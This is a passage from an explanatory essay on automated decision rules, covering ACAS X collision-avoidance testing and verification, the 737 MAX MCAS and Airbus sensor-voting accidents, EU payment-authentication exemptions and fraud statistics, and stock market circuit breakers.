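A drop of about half in simulated risk is therefore plausible, but the exact percentage depends on the encounters and the version tested, and sometimes on very few events. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's test, the probability of a near collision was about 10 in a million with ACAS X and 26 in a million with TCAS II. They ran each of the 500,000 encounters twice, so if every run counted equally, the 63% reduction would be based on about 36 near collisions. All four sets of figures also come from people working on ACAS X.

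Asmar and Kochenderfer's comparison isolates the effect of the decision rule better than the medical trials do. Both systems received equally noisy sensor readings and could give much the same advice, although ACAS X also processed the readings differently. But the test compares ACAS X's computed table with the many handwritten thresholds in TCAS II, so it doesn't show how either system would compare with the best single threshold.

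### Rules the engineers added by hand

The computer produced only part of ACAS X. Its table assumes that the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system, but if both aircraft have one, they need to avoid both climbing or both descending.

Asmar and Kochenderfer measured the effect of coordination with the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it:

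| System on both aircraft | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| ACAS X table, no coordination | 0.049 |
| With a rule against choosing the same direction | 0.011 |
| And a rule that the first choice of direction stands | 0.0059 |
| Full ACAS X, with further handwritten rules | 0.0033 |
| TCAS II | 0.0088 |

Without coordination, the computed table was more than five times as risky as TCAS II, so much of the final system's advantage depends on rules people wrote after watching simulated encounters go wrong.

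One of these rules stops an aircraft from reversing its advice for ten seconds in certain close encounters. The rule helped when both pilots obeyed, but it raised the risk ratio from 0.025 to 0.029 when the pilot of the lower-priority aircraft ignored the advice. Pilots do sometimes ignore advice, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, when one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of TCAS.

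The costs are also less objective than they look. Asmar and Kochenderfer chose them after several rounds of tuning, and some serve as prohibitions. For example, certain minor advisories during crossing manoeuvres have a cost of 1, the same as a near collision, which keeps the system from giving them.

Kochenderfer and colleagues describe six rounds in which experts examined the results, asked for changes and ran the tests again. Given the cry-wolf effect, this is a reasonable way to find out what pilots will accept. But the team used the same four sources of encounters for tuning and evaluation, so the results may overstate how well ACAS X performs. A new set of encounters that the team had not used for tuning would be a fairer test.

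### When pilots or traffic differ from the model

The toy encounter shows how a wrong model can produce bad advice. Suppose a "climb" alert fails 2% of the time instead of 0.2%, perhaps because pilots are slower than the designers assumed. With 20 seconds left and both aircraft at the same altitude, the old table still recommends waiting, which has a true expected cost of 0.012, compared with 0.004 for an immediate alert.

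Asmar and Kochenderfer tested slower pilots in their simulations. They varied the response of one pilot, here the one whose aircraft had priority:

| That pilot's response | TCAS II risk ratio | ACAS X risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 5 seconds at first | 0.0088 | 0.0033 |
| Two seconds slower | 0.0125 | 0.0074 |
| None | 0.074 | 0.038 |

A two-second delay in the pilot's response more than doubled the risk with ACAS X, which uses an optimised table, but raised it by only about 40% with TCAS II. ACAS X with a slow pilot was still safer than TCAS II with a normal one.

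A more serious mismatch was that the designers had left parallel landings out of the model behind the table, because aircraft on parallel approaches fly close together but are rarely in danger. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X gave 10,363 advisories during these landings, compared with 7,580 for TCAS II. The engineers found this only because they tested parallel landings separately.

ACAS Xo is an optional extension of ACAS X for operations such as parallel approaches. A computed table is easier to update than thousands of lines of handwritten rules because engineers can change the model and run the optimisation again, but they first have to notice that the traffic has changed.

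### Checking the advice by proof

Simulation can miss dangerous situations that the encounter model rarely generates. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used mathematical proof to look for such situations. They worked with the ACAS X developers, and the FAA paid for the study.

They first defined a safe region for each kind of advice. A near collision is impossible if the other aircraft is in that region and keeps flying straight, and the pilot follows the advice as assumed. They proved this with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. They then compared the proven regions with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion combinations of its grid points.

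Assuming pilots took three seconds to respond, the advice was unsafe at 2.3% of these points even though safer advice existed. At the other 97.7%, either the advice was safe or no advice would have been safe.

In one case, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards another that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both had carried on, the climbing aircraft would have passed about 1,000 feet above the other. ACAS X told the climbing aircraft's pilot not to climb. If the pilot had levelled off immediately, the two aircraft would have passed within 67 feet vertically about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the error mainly to a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

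The 2.3% is a share of grid points, not of flights. The grid is finer where aircraft are close together vertically, and many of its points may rarely occur in real traffic. The proof also treats the first advice as final, but ACAS X can often correct it a second later. Jeannin and colleagues say their safe regions may therefore be too strict.

In other ways, the check was too lenient. It assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and covered only the grid points. ACAS X interpolates the costs between grid points, and the action with the lowest interpolated cost may not be the best one at any neighbouring point. The check also left out the handwritten rules for coordination and flight near the ground.

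Jeannin and colleagues discussed three remedies with the developers. The optimisation could penalise unsafe advice heavily, a separate check could replace such advice in flight, or the system could add a penalty after consulting the table. The separate check would act as a veto and have the advantage of using conditions derived from a proof, but it would protect aircraft only when they behaved as the proof assumes.

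### Approved but hardly in use

The airliner version, ACAS Xa, has taken longer to arrive than its developers hoped. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, expected airlines to begin fitting it voluntarily between 2020 and 2023. International standards have allowed it since November 2022. The US FAA stopped taking applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. But *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) reports that no manufacturer had applied to certify ACAS Xa by September 2023.

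Europe approved ACAS Xa for use from March 2025. A month later, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there, because some components needed approval and manufacturers might not have equipment ready. The published advantage over TCAS II therefore comes from simulation, supported by flight tests such as one in 2013 with more than 120 planned encounters.

Like TCAS II, the version of ACAS X that Asmar and Kochenderfer describe gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, however high the computed risk. This limit has attracted attention since January 2025, when a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A February 2026 draft of the U.S. House's *ALERT Act* (2026) would require the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could give advisories at lower altitudes. The House passed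 the bill that April by 396 to 10, according to Acron Aviation's *Cleared for take off*.

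## Accident investigations in aviation

Pilots carry out most TCAS II and ACAS X advisories themselves. Other equipment moves an aircraft's controls directly, and investigators have examined several flights on which false readings made it act wrongly or fail to act. All the cases below involve the angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the side of the fuselage that measures the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift.

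### A tail that moved on one reading

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. According to a review by the FAA (2020), these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

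MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a limit that depended on speed, the software moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took about nine seconds.

The MCAS rule was already a decision matrix by the definition used here, because it combined the flaps, the autopilot, the speed and the angle of attack. But only the angle of attack indicated that a stall was near, and it came from one sensor. The aircraft had a sensor and a flight control computer on each side. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, the computer in charge alternated between flights. MCAS used only the sensor on that computer's side.

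Pilots could stop a stabiliser movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could move the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to undo each movement completely.

On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS was meant to act while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing also disabled this cut-out whenever MCAS was active. Pilots therefore could not stop MCAS by pulling back.

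### Lion Air 610

On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX after repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the automated flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely, but their fault report did not mention that they had cut the power or that a stall warning had shaken the captain's control column throughout the flight.

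The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610, with 189 people on board. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off, but retracted them almost three minutes later. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of this second retraction. Neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS, so the crew had no reason to connect it with the flaps.

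Over the next five minutes, MCAS made 21 nose-down movements, about one every 15 seconds, according to KNKT. The crew countered each one with the switches. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who used the switches more briefly. In less than a minute the stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, while the first officer pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

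The left and right sensor readings had differed by about 21 degrees for the whole flight. A warning of this difference could have alerted the crew or the engineers, but on the 737 MAX it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Lion Air's aircraft did not have the warning.

### A second crash and a disputed report

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The FAA had concluded from the earlier flight to Jakarta that an average crew with no warning could identify the problem and deal with it. By then, one crew had coped and another had not, which was very little evidence for a claim about average crews.

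On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to the Ethiopian transport minister, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Ethiopia Releases Final Boeing 737 MAX Accident Report, U.S. Authorities Question Report*, the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor failed just after take-off. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

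Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. Foreign investigators who had taken part thought this was incomplete. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) published its own comments after the Ethiopians left them out of the report, objecting that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the crash, but that some of those involved thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater part in the sequence of events.

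The Indonesian investigators had spread responsibility more widely, naming nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610, several of which concerned Boeing's assumptions. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing, following FAA guidance, had expected pilots to respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* reports that, because of such assumptions, using a single sensor had met all certification requirements.

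Other failures came before the flight. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The engineer in Denpasar lacked the recommended test equipment and used an alternative test that should still have revealed the error, but he did not record the readings. He gave investigators a photograph of the captain's display, supposedly taken after the repair, but the display showed a time before the sensor had arrived.

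Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the definition of a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Nine factors can all meet this definition, so listing them does not show how much the sensor rule contributed to the accident.

### The redesign

In November 2020 the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again, on condition that airlines installed new software:

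| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Both. MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Start | Angle above the limit | Angle rises from below the limit to above it, with flaps up and a pilot flying by hand |
| Repetition | Possible five seconds after pilots release the switches | Only after the angle has fallen well below the limit |
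| Size of movement | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Up to 2.5 degrees for each high-angle event |
| Total movement | No limit on repeated commands | Pilots can always hold level flight with the column alone |
| Warning that sensors disagree | Only with an optional display | On every aircraft |

The two sensors' readings on flight 610 differed by 21 degrees, so the comparison alone would have shut MCAS off. The limit on repetition might also have been enough to prevent the crash, since the crew recovered from the first ten-second movement of the stabilizer.

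The software can detect when its two sensors disagree but cannot identify which one is wrong, so it stops using both. This fallback is acceptable for MCAS because the aircraft needs MCAS only for the feel of the controls in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly.

The comparison also uses a fixed threshold, and a sensor that is wrong by four degrees would pass. As a second safeguard against such errors, the new software takes the middle value of the two sensor readings and its own previous result. If the previous result is 2 and the sensors read 5 and 9, the new result is 5, and it stays at 5 if the readings don't change. When the angle is rising, the software therefore follows the lower sensor, so in effect MCAS starts only when both sensors are above the limit.

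As an exception, if the aircraft detects a failure in one sensor's wiring, MCAS keeps working with the other sensor. The aircraft is then relying on a single sensor again. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and if one occurred, the protection would come from limiting MCAS to one movement.

The FAA also required new pilot training and a test of both sensors on every aircraft, and Boeing added a check in which each flight computer monitors the other's stabiliser commands. The FAA wanted safety to no longer depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure.

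### Qantas 72 and the spikes that got through

The Airbus aircraft in the next three cases have three angle-of-attack sensors. Their flight computers lower the nose automatically if they calculate that the wing is close to a stall, and in normal operation the pilots cannot override this by pulling back on the sidestick. Shutting this protection down at the first disagreement between sensors would remove a safeguard against crashes. With a third sensor, the computers can reject one faulty reading and keep the protection active.

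On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. One of its three air data units, which process sensor readings for the flight computers, began to send brief false values. Two minutes later, the computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

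The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling, according to FlightGlobal. A weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that 119 people were injured. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened.

The computers had a filter for false readings. In *AF447*, on a pilots' forum, petermcleland (2009) posted a passage from the investigators' interim report in which Airbus advised that the filter would stop most kinds of error, including a "runaway" reading. But it could not handle several spikes from one unit in a particular pattern.

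A simplified filter shows how repeated spikes can defeat such a rule. Suppose that after any sudden jump, a computer keeps the last good value for one second and then accepts the next reading. A single short spike does no harm because it ends within that second. But if another spike arrives exactly one second after the first, the computer accepts it as real.

Only one of the three units on flight 72 was faulty, but a flaw in the logic that combined their signals let its errors through. Airbus redesigned that logic, and the Australian investigators were confident that the same type of accident would not happen again. Their confidence applies to the pattern of spikes they now know about, not to every pattern a faulty unit could produce.

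### Two frozen sensors near Perpignan

Seven weeks later, an XL Airways Germany Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, for an end-of-lease check flight. Maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the angle-of-attack sensors, and water had got into two of them. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) explains that the water froze at altitude. Both sensors jammed in level flight at about 32,000 feet and did not move again.

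The rule could handle one faulty sensor, but here two were wrong in the same way. They had frozen in normal cruise, so they kept indicating a safe angle as the aircraft slowed down. SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* reports that the blockage disabled the stall protection.

The crew did not know this, and they slowed the aircraft at low altitude to show that the protection worked. It never activated, the aircraft stalled, and all seven people on board died. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a later paper from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes the crew as demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. Someone checking a system has to allow for the possibility that it will fail.

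The investigators mainly blamed how the crew carried out the flight. The crew had improvised their procedures and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, had too little training and experience for such checks. A crew that ran the same test at a safe height might have recovered from the stall and reported a faulty sensor.

By December 2012, Airbus pilots had an emergency procedure for blocked sensors, which users of a pilots' forum discussed in *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (2012). Pilots were to switch off two of the three air data units, which disables the stall protection. This helps when the protection activates when it shouldn't, but it would not have saved the crew at Perpignan, who were relying on a protection that had already failed.

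### The same vote over Spain

On November 5, 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao towards Munich. Two of its angle-of-attack sensors had frozen. The third still worked, but its reading differed from theirs by more than the permitted amount, so the computers rejected it, as AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports. Voting between sensors had also excluded the working one at Perpignan six years earlier.

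This time the frozen reading was too high instead of too low. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the German investigators, BFU, the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display just below 31,000 feet and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft began to descend, and pulling back on the sidestick did not stop it.

A second input, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, made the error worse. The protection starts to act at a smaller angle when the aircraft flies faster, because the wing stalls at a smaller angle. According to a bulletin to pilots quoted in *OEB Alpha Prot*, the aircraft speeds up as the nose drops, which lowers the limit further, so a frozen reading stays above it and the computers continue to push the nose down. With a working sensor, the reading would have fallen as the nose dropped, and the command would have ended.

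The aircraft lost 4,000 feet before the crew regained control with two of the three air data units off, which made the computers drop the protection. One of those two units was for the sensor that the system had already rejected. Nobody was hurt. The European regulator then issued an emergency directive on blocked sensors, which a forum post titled *A330/A340 EAD (AoA PROBES)* quotes.

The Lufthansa crew may have known about the earlier procedure for blocked sensors. If so, one difference from Lion Air 610 was that someone had told the Lufthansa pilots how the automation could fail and how to switch it off.

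### Comparing and limiting

A rule with one sensor fails when that sensor fails. A vote fails when most of its sensors fail together, as the arithmetic of shared causes predicts, and Qantas 72 shows that it can also fail because of how it handles a single bad source. The cases suggest different answers on whether it helps to compare sensors or to limit what the system may do:

| Case | Comparing sensors | Limiting the system's commands |
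|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 | Would probably have shut MCAS off | Would have left the pilots more control |
| Qantas 72 | Already in use, but the spikes got through | Might have reduced the injuries |
| XL Airways 888T | Already in use, but two faulty sensors agreed | No help, because the protection did not act |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Already in use, but two faulty sensors agreed | Would probably have reduced the loss of height |

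A limit on an automated action is useful because it works without identifying which sensor reading is false, but it also restricts correct actions. Boeing could limit MCAS without losing much because the software only adjusted the feel of the controls. If Airbus let its stall protection lower the nose only slightly, a frozen sensor would do less harm, but the protection might not get an aircraft out of a real stall.

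Pilots' actions could serve as another signal. A pilot who keeps pulling back while the computer pushes the nose down has probably noticed that something is wrong. But pilots also pull back by mistake when an aircraft is about to stall, which is when the protection has to overrule them. A designer who lets pilots override the protection must therefore accept that some will do so wrongly.

### The flights nobody investigates

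These reports leave out the flights on which the same rules prevented an accident. If a vote catches 98 of 100 dangerous false readings, investigators write two reports about voting failures, and the other 98 flights appear at most in a maintenance log.

Two crashes involving a single sensor and three failures of systems with several sensors do not show which design fails more often. Comparing the designs would require the number of flights with each and the number of sensor faults on those flights. The German investigators wanted to estimate how likely the Lufthansa incident was to happen again, but AeroInside reports that they were still trying to establish how reliable the sensors were and did not fully know the algorithms that compared them.

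Maintenance records from the redesigned 737 MAX could provide part of the missing count. The aircraft records a maintenance item whenever a disagreement between its sensors shuts MCAS off. If regulators collected these records from every airline, they would know how often the sensor comparison had shut MCAS off, but not how many of those flights would otherwise have crashed.

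## Rules observed in operation in finance

Payment companies in the European Union, unlike accident investigators, have to report both the total value of payments and the value of fraudulent ones. They also work under a published decision matrix, so fraudsters can read it too.

### Skipping the second check

When someone in the EU pays online, the payment provider (usually their bank or card issuer) normally has to carry out *strong customer authentication*. The payer proves their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires these proofs to generate a code that works once, for one amount and one payee. To guard against common-cause failure, a breach of one proof must not make the others unreliable. If one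 phone handles both proofs, the provider has to add protections, such as separate secure environments inside the phone.

Because the extra step is a nuisance, Article 18 lets a provider skip it for remote payments that pose little risk. The automated action here is accepting a payment without strong authentication, and the fallback is asking the customer to authenticate. The largest payment a provider may exempt depends on its own recent fraud rate:

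| Payments of up to | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

No payment above €500 qualifies. The provider must also check each payment in real time for six warning signs:

- abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer
- unusual information about the payer's device or software
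- malware in any session of the authentication procedure
- a known fraud scenario
- an abnormal location of the payer
- a high-risk location of the payee

Any one of these rules out the exemption, however good the payment's risk score is. The provider has to calculate that score from inputs that include the customer's past spending, but the regulation sets no cut-off. The provider chooses the cut-off and decides how unusual a purchase must be to count as abnormal. The EBA and ECB explain that providers take on liability for unauthorised payments that they exempt, so a provider that is too lenient pays for the mistake.

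Suppose a customer uses her card to buy a €180 coat online, and her provider's card fraud rate is 0.05%, which is low enough for payments of up to €250. She is at home with her usual phone, she often buys clothes, and the shop is in a low-risk country. If the score is also good enough, the payment goes through without a second check. For a €300 coat she would have to authenticate, because a payment of that size requires a provider fraud rate of 0.01% or less. The EBA reads the bands the same way in an answer to a question about them. She would also have to authenticate for the €180 coat if the provider found malware in the session.

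The table mostly avoids Cox's problem of putting risks in the wrong order. At the maximum permitted card fraud rate for each ceiling, fraud losses would average 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. The regulation is therefore strictest where a single fraud costs most. The €500 ceiling also limits the loss from any one exempted payment, even if nobody recognises it as fraud, much as the redesigned MCAS limits the effect of a false sensor reading.

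### Losing the exemption

The fraud rate in the table covers all of a provider's remote payments of the same type, whether or not the customer authenticated. The provider calculates it by dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all these payments over a rolling 90 days. It must count a fraudulent payment even if it recovers the money.

This calculation can hide a poor screening model. Suppose a provider handles €80 million of authenticated card payments with a fraud rate of 0.02%, and €20 million of exempted card payments with a fraud rate of 0.2%. Total fraud is €56,000, or 0.056%, so the provider may exempt payments of up to €250, even though the fraud rate among its exempted payments is more than three times the permitted rate. Providers must record the fraud rate for each exemption separately, so a regulator who asked for the figures would see the problem.

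If the overall fraud rate rises above the limit, the provider must tell its regulator at once and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption in that band. In the coat example, a rise from 0.05% to 0.08% would end the exemption for payments between €100 and €250 but not for smaller ones. The provider can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the limit, once it has given the regulator evidence of the improvement. An auditor checks the model and the reported fraud rates every year, and the auditor must be external in the first year and at least every third year after that.

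A single threshold has no such feedback unless someone, such as a regulator, adds it. The feedback is slow, so thieves who find a weakness in the scoring model can exploit it for about six months before the provider has to stop using the exemption. A small provider can also lose the exemption through bad luck, because €6,000 of fraud on €10 million of remote card payments in a quarter is enough to reach the 0.06% limit.

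### Fraud among exempted payments

The EBA and ECB publish fraud rates by value for remote card payments that customers did not strongly authenticate. In 2024 they were:

| Reason for skipping authentication | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Payee on the customer's trusted list | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Transaction risk analysis (Article 18) | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Small amount | 0.10% | 0.11% |
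| Recurring payment | 0.14% | 0.13% |
| Payment started by the merchant | 0.15% | 0.12% |

The fraud rate for all remote card payments, authenticated or not, was 0.091%, so payments that providers had screened as low-risk had about the average rate of fraud. Those payments also went through without the second check, and the screening seems to have roughly made up for that.

The third row allows a rough comparison with a much simpler rule, the small-amount exemption, which needs no risk score. It covers payments of up to €30 if the customer has spent no more than €100, or made no more than five such payments, since last authenticating. Payments under Article 18 can be more than ten times as large, yet they had slightly less fraud per euro. That favours the matrix, but thieves may prefer small payments for other reasons, such as testing whether a stolen card number still works. The two exemptions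 probably also cover different shops and customers.

According to the EBA (2025), new kinds of fraud often target exempted payments. The high rates in the table are consistent with this, but they would also appear if thieves tried stolen card numbers everywhere without targeting exemptions, because the attempts would mostly succeed where nobody asked for a second proof of identity.

It is just as hard to tell how much the authentication itself reduces fraud. Within the European Economic Area, card payments without it had twice the fraud rate of card payments with it. Among credit transfers, authenticated ones have the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB point out that providers exempt many low-risk transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts. Both comparisons mix the effect of authentication with the choice of which payments to authenticate. The figures also don't allow a before-and-after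 comparison, because they cover the whole area only from 2022 and the requirement dates from 2020.

### Customers who authenticate the fraud themselves

Strong authentication is of little use if the real customer sends the money. Transfers in which a fraudster had manipulated the payer rose from 65% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 to 74% in 2024, while the total value of credit-transfer fraud rose by 24%, to €2.5 billion. On these figures, manipulation accounts for the entire increase. It grew from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other credit-transfer fraud fell from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

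Most of the warning signs in Article 18 are meant to detect someone posing as the customer. A customer who believes a caller from "the fraud department" uses her own phone at home, and her password and fingerprint are genuine. Even a code valid for only one amount and one payee does not help if she thinks she is moving her savings to a safe account. Only a known fraud scenario, a suspicious payee or an unusual payment is likely to reveal the fraud.

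Who pays for the fraud also affects where a bank should set its threshold. Customers bore about 85% of losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024. If a wrong freeze costs the invented bank €900, its threshold for a €900 fraud is 0.5 when it refunds the full loss. If it bears only 15% of the loss, or €135, the threshold that minimises its own costs is 0.87. The bank would then knowingly let through many payments that were more likely than not to be fraudulent, and adding inputs to its rule would not change that.

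Courts and legislators are now shifting some of these costs. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) concerns a Polish customer who entered her login details on a copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. The court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank may then try to recover the money, but has to prove the negligence. A customer who was persuaded to make the payment herself may be worse off. The EBA and ECB suggest that customers bear so much of the loss partly because providers may treat every authenticated payment as authorised.

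The planned Payment Services Regulation would cover some of these customers. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that consumers could claim a refund if a fraudster impersonated their payment provider, provided they promptly told the provider and the police and had not been grossly negligent. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, the refund right would not cover investment scams, romance scams or scams by fake police officers.

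The regulation would also give banks better inputs by requiring providers to share information about suspected fraud, much like the report from another bank in the invented bank's table. Providers would also have to check, on all credit transfers, whether the payee's name matches the account number. Euro-area providers have had to offer this check on euro transfers since October 2025. A mismatch is useful evidence because it does not depend on what the customer believes, although a thief can get around the check by telling the customer the account holder's real name.

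The Council of the EU adopted its position in October 2026, and the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its final vote for 14 December. The Paypers expects the main refund rules to take effect between November 2028 and January 2029, and the wider name check in mid-2029.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

Thieves try to stay on the safe side of a threshold, but a threshold can also attract people. Stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when prices have fallen by a set amount. Bloomberg's *Circuit Breakers* traces the American ones to the October 1987 crash, when the Dow Jones index fell 23%. The halt is meant to give people time to think and to limit panic.

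China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell far enough to trigger both. On 7 January, the index had fallen 5% within 15 minutes of opening. It reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming, which ended trading about half an hour after the market opened. MIT Sloan reports that the breaker tripped on two of its first four days and that China quickly abolished it.

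After the pause, a further fall of only about 2 percentage points would stop trading until the next morning, so investors who wanted to sell that day had a reason to hurry. If enough of them sold early to avoid being shut out, they would cause the fall they were worried about.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market that closes when the price falls to a set trigger, and whose investors know this rule. As the price approaches the trigger, volatility rises sharply and the market becomes more likely to reach it, which economists call the *magnet effect*. Trading also increases, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. The researchers report that market data support these predictions. For an automated rule, this means that the score depends on the threshold. For example, a 4% fall is more likely to reach 5% in a market that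 closes at 5% than in one that stays open.

A review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy describes the theoretical results on circuit breakers as mixed. Most suggest that halts are worse than uninterrupted trading because they delay price changes that would happen anyway, but Kodres and O'Brien (1994) found that price limits can sometimes benefit society. The CFA Institute (2016), an association of investment professionals, supports circuit breakers as a last resort while accepting that they slow the market's response to real news.

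China's experience alone can't settle the dispute, because share prices were already falling for other reasons in January 2016 and nobody knows how they would have moved over those four days without the breaker. The speed of the second fall on 7 January fits the magnet effect well, but investors acting on bad news they had absorbed during the pause could have sold just as quickly.

In 1988, the New York Stock Exchange set its first trigger for halting trading at a fall of 250 points in the Dow, which was then about 12%. By October 1997 the trigger had been raised to 350 points, but the index had risen so much faster that this was only about 4.5%. The Dow fell that far on 27 October, and trading stopped for half an hour. Less than half an hour after trading resumed, the index reached the second trigger and the market closed early, although the day's percentage fall was smaller than the one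 required for even a first halt in 1988. The exchange switched to percentage triggers the following year.

### A separate band for each share

The market-wide circuit breaker, one of two kinds of trading halt now used in the US, still has three fixed thresholds. Falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 index each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the day. The first two thresholds are six percentage points apart, three times the gap in China's former circuit breaker.

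The other kind, called *limit up-limit down*, applies to one share or fund at a time. Exchanges calculate a reference price, roughly the average over the past five minutes, and do not allow trades too far above or below it. If the best available price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for five minutes. The width of the band depends on the type of security and its price:

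| Price of the security | Large companies and selected funds | Other shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

In 2015 the bands were also twice as wide in the first 15 minutes and the last 25 minutes of the trading day. A large company's share with a reference price of $50 could therefore trade between $47.50 and $52.50 at noon, but between $45 and $55 just after the market opened.

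This rule is a decision matrix, and share price and time of day are sensible inputs to it. A ten-cent move is 10% of a $1 share but only 0.2% of a $50 one, and prices jump more in the morning as investors react to overnight news. The moving reference price should also weaken the magnet effect, because the trigger changes with the market during the day. However, the matrix contributed to the disorder on 24 August 2015.

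### The morning of 24 August 2015

Share prices fell sharply in Asia and Europe before the US market opened that day. According to staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, exchanges then paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, an average of almost three pauses each. The prices of some exchange-traded funds fell by more than a third for a few minutes, although the shares they held had fallen much less.

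Such a fund owns a basket of shares. Professional traders keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many shares opened late and trading in others was paused, so the traders could not value the baskets or sell the shares in them. Many traders withdrew, the funds' prices fell to the lower limits of their price bands, and trading in the funds stopped too. Each pause also removed a price that someone needed to value something else.

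The table treated every security separately, so it had no input for how many others had already been paused. Even if each of its narrowest bands was sensible on its own, a single cause could trigger hundreds of pauses. A single threshold for each security would have had the same weakness.

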